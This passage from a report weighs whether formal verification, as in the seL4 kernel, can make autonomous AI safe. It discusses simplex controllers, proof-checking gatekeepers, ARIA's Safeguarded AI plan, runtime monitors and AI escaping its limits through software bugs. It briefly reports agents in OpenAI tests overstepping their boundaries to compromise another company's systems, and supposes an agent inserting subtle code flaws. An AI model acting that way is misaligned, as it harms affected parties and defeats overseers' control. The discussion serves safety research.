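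Kry10, a company that builds an operating system on seL4, wants to close that gap. Matt Brecknell, who described the work in 2025, is developing a logic for proving that components that run at the same time, and may run forever, together meet their specifications. The logic is meant to let proofs about components use seL4's separation guarantees directly. The main difficulty is concurrency. The original proof relied on the fact that nothing interrupts the kernel while it handles a request on a single processor core, but ordinary programs can be interrupted by other programs at almost any point.

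Brecknell called the framework a work in progress. At the same summit, Thomas Sewell and Rob Sison of UNSW said verifying a complete system of several components to the kernel's standard "remains to be solved". Part of the problem is the system calls that wait for another program, for which Sison's group had only partial proofs in mid-2026. So Rajan is right about what people can prove today, at least for systems verified as thoroughly as seL4. The work on contracts suggests that composition is a hard engineering problem, and I see no result showing it is impossible.

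### Products and demonstrations

Some organisations already rely on seL4. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that it uses the kernel to keep parts of systems separate in several high-assurance settings, some of which would once have needed specially built hardware. It says this has saved money. The NCSC began studying seL4 in 2016 and has helped pay for the proofs on 64-bit Arm. The Dutch company MEP runs seL4 in a voice system that connects air traffic and maritime controllers with pilots and ships' captains. UNSW's *Trustworthy systems* lists a secure communication device made by the Australian company Penten, which several defence forces use.

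NIO uses seL4 as the kernel for two versions of SkyOS, the operating system it develops for its electric cars. In its summit abstracts, NIO presents SkyOS as a product line but does not say how many cars run the seL4 versions.

Collins Aerospace's work is still a demonstration. It is part of PROVERS, a DARPA programme that began in 2024 and aims to let ordinary software engineers use formal methods. Klein's company is on the Collins team. By 2025 the team had run Collins's RapidEdge software, which coordinates several unmanned aircraft, in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a mission in a simulation that included the real computing hardware. Because the software was unmodified, this corresponds roughly to the first of Boeing's four steps, and most of the security benefit should come from the later steps. The team plans to divide the software into several virtual machines, rewrite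 selected parts in Rust and verify critical properties. Darren Cofer, who leads the team, wrote in an abstract for CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026) that defence and aerospace companies still face barriers to adopting formal methods.

Regulation may remove one such barrier in Europe. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will apply in full from December 2027, and manufacturers that follow its official technical standards will be presumed to comply. The draft standard for operating systems did not originally mention formal verification, so the maker of a verified kernel would still have had to provide weaker evidence, such as results from a tool that looks for memory errors. June Andronick, who heads both Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, proposed adding formal verification as a way to establish functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. She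 reported in the seL4 Foundation's 2026 abstracts that the drafters had accepted all three additions, but they had not yet finalised the standard.

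## Whether proof can make autonomous AI safe

A verified kernel cannot by itself solve problems like the helicopter's power line, and autonomous AI constantly raises such problems because it chooses its own actions in situations its designers may not have foreseen. In 2014 Klein thought that a simple, verified component could keep some such systems within safe limits. Advocates of "provably safe" AI want to go further and let a powerful AI act only when a proof shows the action is safe. Sceptics doubt that anyone can define "safe" precisely enough, or model the world well enough, for that proof to mean much.

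### A simple controller that watches a complex one

Klein told MIRI that nobody yet had very good solutions for highly autonomous systems. As a first step he suggested the simplex architecture, which gives a vehicle two controllers:

1. In normal operation, a complex controller steers the vehicle. It may be far too complicated to verify.
2. A simple safety controller, for which engineers can provide high assurance, runs in the background. It checks only whether the vehicle is still within safe limits.
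3. If a fault, an attack or a defect in the complex controller takes the vehicle to those limits, the safety controller takes over.
4. The safety controller puts the vehicle into a safe mode. A drone might fly home or land in a free spot.

Suppose a drone must not cross a fence. It flies at up to 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the safety controller checks the drone's position ten times a second, the drone can travel another 2 metres between checks. The safety controller must therefore take over whenever a check finds the drone less than 42 metres from the fence. The drone then stops in time, whatever the complex controller was doing.

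Engineers have to verify the safety controller, the switch between the controllers, and the separation that stops the complex controller from interfering. A kernel like seL4 can provide that separation. They don't have to verify the complex controller, even if it is a neural network. But safety still depends on the sensors and on the assumed braking rate. If a strong tailwind halves the drone's deceleration, it needs 80 metres to stop and overshoots the fence by about 40 metres, even though the code is correct.

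Klein said the design doesn't work for everything. It needs a safe mode and enough time to reach it. An AI agent that has just emailed a secret to a stranger has neither, because it can't take the email back. A safety component would have to check the email before it was sent.

### Where proof is worth the effort

To judge where verification helps, Klein used a distinction made by John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, between the chance that a system is perfect and the uncertainty of the world around it. Verification raises the chance of perfection but does not reduce the uncertainty of the world. Klein said that even a perfect system can fail because a part overheats or because someone drops it into a volcano.

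A simplified formula illustrates the point. Let p be the chance that the system is perfect, q the failure rate if it is imperfect, and e the rate of failures that come from the world. Then

total failure ≈ (1 − p)q + e

With q = 0.01, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 has these effects:

| Failure from the world (e) | Total failure at p = 0.9 | Total failure at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00101 | 0.00011 |
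| 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.5001 |

The extra verification cuts failures to about a ninth in a predictable world, but it changes almost nothing where the world causes failure half the time. Klein concluded that verification helps most where engineers can describe both the requirements and the system precisely.

Verification can still help make an AI safe in a messy environment, because e depends on the property as well as the environment. Wind, birds and bad maps may often stop a drone from delivering its parcel, but they will much less often push it over a fence that the safety controller enforces. The simplex architecture is useful because it replaces a broad property with a narrow one, for which e is small.

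Randomness inside a program is a lesser obstacle to proof. Klein gave the example of FireWire, a standard for connecting devices. Its protocol makes some decisions by a virtual coin flip, but people can still prove definite claims about it. Language models usually generate text partly at random too, but that alone would not prevent people from proving claims about them.

### Systems that reason for themselves

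Klein said that designers of the autonomous vehicles of 2014 planned for classes of problems rather than trying to predict everything. A self-driving car's software doesn't have to identify an obstacle as an animal, debris or a child if it can detect that something is in the way and err on the side of caution. It also only has to be a lot safer than human drivers, which is much easier than being perfect.

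Klein thought that a system that reasoned for itself could be safe if its reasoning were sound, meaning that it drew only conclusions that followed from its premises, and if engineers could explore what that reasoning implied in the situations they expected. He considered this very hard, because even simple problems in automated reasoning can take enormous computing power. Sound reasoning can also surprise people, as in Isaac Asimov's stories, where robots obey their laws perfectly and still do things that nobody expected. Klein said that nobody could verify the safety of a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour, by definition, and that people would have to deal with it more as they deal with each other than as they deal with machines.

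This claim is too strong if it means nobody can prove anything useful about such a system. seL4's integrity theorem, for instance, holds whatever the programs on the kernel do. Klein's simplex design works the same way. Engineers can prove limits on what an unpredictable system can do, provided they know which limits matter and can enforce them from outside.

Klein also said that autonomous programs that did their own reasoning were "closer to science fiction than reality". That remark is now out of date. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann cites a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job the testers estimated would take human engineers two to 17 weeks. Klein had trouble imagining that regulators would accept systems with unexpected behaviour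 of their own, but software agents reached the public without the kind of approval an aircraft needs. Agents have also behaved unexpectedly. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI acknowledges that agents in its internal tests went beyond their intended boundaries and compromised another company's systems, which nobody had told them to target.

These agents don't meet Klein's condition of sound reasoning. A language model learns from examples to produce the steps of an argument, and nothing in its design ensures that each step follows from the one before.

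### Checking each action

Advocates of provable safety try to avoid this problem by checking what the AI produces, regardless of how it reasoned. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They would put a small trusted program, called a gatekeeper, between the AI and the world. The AI must submit each solution with a proof that the solution meets a specification, and the gatekeeper lets the solution through only if the proof is valid. As with AI-written proofs of software, nobody has to trust the AI. Omohundro thinks the effort is unavoidable because he expects powerful AI to find and exploit the weaknesses of any system that lacks such a proof.

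*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a general scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to establish that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The seL4 proof has counterparts to all three, but its world model covers little more than the C language and a processor. The new scheme would need models of whatever the AI can affect, which might be a power grid or a hospital.

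ARIA's programme is the largest test of these ideas covered in this report. It started in 2024 to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. By May 2026, ARIA thought timely international agreement on this was less likely and had turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It also moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, because AI had advanced faster than it expected.

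Ammann cites seL4's part in HACMS as evidence that verified components can withstand skilled attackers on real machines. The document adds that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size, which ARIA hopes AI will change. The agenda for the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) lists Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, as a speaker from ARIA. HACMS is a good precedent for cybersecurity, but it gives much less support to ARIA's later aim of guarantees for energy, transport and medical devices, because its seL4 proofs covered software and did not cover weather or terrain.

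Muehlhauser had suggested a more ambitious use of Klein's work three weeks before he published the interview. In a *conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy* (2014), known from a paraphrased summary, he imagined an AI with a verified core that made its decisions and unverified software that handled vision and movement, much as unverified drivers run on top of seL4. He thought the core might be a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4 within a couple of decades, though someone would still have to decide what values to give it.

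AI has developed almost the other way round. In an agent based on a language model, a huge neural network makes the decisions, and people know how to verify only the conventional software around it.

### Specifying harm

Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, told Muehlhauser in the same conversation that people were already fairly good at proving that programs met formal requirements. He said it was much harder to find requirements that matched what people intuitively wanted.

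The formula above can show how much this matters. A system is perfect only if its specification is right and the system meets it. If these have independent probabilities s and c, the probability that the system is perfect is p = s·c. A proof can bring c close to 1, but p can never exceed s. With s = 0.99 and q = 0.01, raising c from 0.9 to 1 cuts failures due to imperfection from 0.00109 to 0.0001, about elevenfold. With s = 0.5, the same proof cuts them only from 0.0055 to 0.005.

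The two sides have argued about DNA synthesis machines, which Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to make provably safe. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, took this to mean proving that each piece of DNA is harmless to humans, and said that it would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs and isn't hostile to verification, but thinks some papers claim far too much for it. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had in mind a simpler system, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would provably make nothing else.

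Omohundro's version looks feasible, at least for the machine's software, and closely resembles Klein's filter for the log file. But the board still has the hard job of judging which sequences are safe and whether someone could combine permitted pieces into something dangerous. A proof can stop an AI from getting around the board's list, but any mistake in the list would remain.

Other harms are hard to list. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. ARIA wants specifications that limit how likely an AI is to cause a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. This suits a power grid, because engineers can agree on what counts as a blackout. Where people disagree about what is harmful or how much risk is acceptable, they must settle that before anyone can prove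 an AI safe. Ammann lists this problem among the programme's open problems.

### Modelling the world

Even with the right specification, a proof about the physical world is only as reliable as its model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part scheme merely moves the problem, because its advocates must show that the model matches reality. Dickson points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain internal faults in the landing software. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from about 0.5 to 0.4.

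Omohundro replied to Dickson that he agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions, because AI would get better at mathematics and future adversaries would become more powerful. He added, in reply to Hatfield-Dodds, that every engineering discipline already works with simplified models. Chip designers, for instance, follow rules that make their chips behave predictably. This is a good reply for machines whose designers control most of what happens inside them, but a weaker one for a robot in a busy street, where the designers control very little.

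ARIA's plan for systems with neural controllers relies partly on certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. One type, a barrier function, assigns a number B(x) to every state x of the system. It must meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- No step of the system leads from a state where B(x) ≤ 0 to one where B(x) > 0.

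If all three hold, the system never reaches an unsafe state. The reasoning is the same as for the invariants in the seL4 proof, and AI can search for the function. But the third condition covers only the steps that the world model allows. In the drone example, if the model left out tailwinds, a drone could have a valid certificate and still cross the fence.

ARIA therefore also wants monitors that check during operation whether observations still fit the model. A monitor could detect that the drone was slowing less than predicted, though perhaps too late to stop it. The plan also addresses Dickson's question of how someone who receives a proof can tell that it describes the machine in front of them.

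Dickson expected AI to help write proofs, but thought it would have to be superintelligent to transform the modelling and specification that come first. AI has since produced proofs of existing software on a scale that no human team could match. Those results don't settle the argument about modelling, because they concern programs. People can write down the rules of a programming language and a processor, but no such rules exist for a busy street.

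### Verifying the AI or what surrounds it

The remaining disagreement is about what to verify. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far too large for existing verification tools. A proof also cannot safely treat the model's parameters as ordinary real numbers, because computers round them and the rounding can cause errors.

Researchers have proved properties of smaller networks. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a system for defining neural networks in Lean and checking results about them. Its developers tried it on classifiers, scientific models and a neural controller. They certified that a classifier was robust, meaning that changing an input by less than a given amount does not change the answer. A robust classifier can still give wrong answers, and it is unclear what the corresponding property would be for a general-purpose agent.

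Verifying the systems around the AI avoids both difficulties, and most of Klein's suggestions were of this kind. When Muehlhauser asked about the next decade of research on high-assurance AI, Klein named operating systems and their wider infrastructure, control and sensing algorithms, and better tools for design and verification.

Several projects in 2026 took this direction. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build verified software for serving language models to users. Such software can run many customers' requests on one processor, so a flaw could expose one customer's data to another. RAND, an American research institute, has examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) opened that question to public discussion.

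Another RAND report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, makes a more concrete proposal. It describes data centres for running AI models. To gain assurance, they would have as few features as possible, as seL4 does, and use formal methods for the most critical components. According to the report, organisations could build them with proven technology. Limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for general use, so the report recommends them for purposes such as national security and emergency response.

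Formally verifying the systems that contain an AI could make it much harder for the AI to escape its limits by exploiting a software bug, but verification can't prevent harm from actions that the limits allow. A perfectly isolated model can still give a doctor bad advice, and an agent with permission to change a company's code can insert a subtle flaw. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and says that verification could secure many vulnerable components without eliminating all risks.

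Gatekeepers could catch some harmful actions that isolation allows, but only if people use them. Some advocates would avoid autonomous agents and build AI tools that only answer formally stated problems. Hatfield-Dodds replies that anyone could easily turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Conventional verified software would also lose out to machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. ARIA's retreat from its hope of a consensus on gatekeepers lends some weight to this worry about competition. Ammann says the programme doesn't require blind trust in AI, but acknowledges that how much AI can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.
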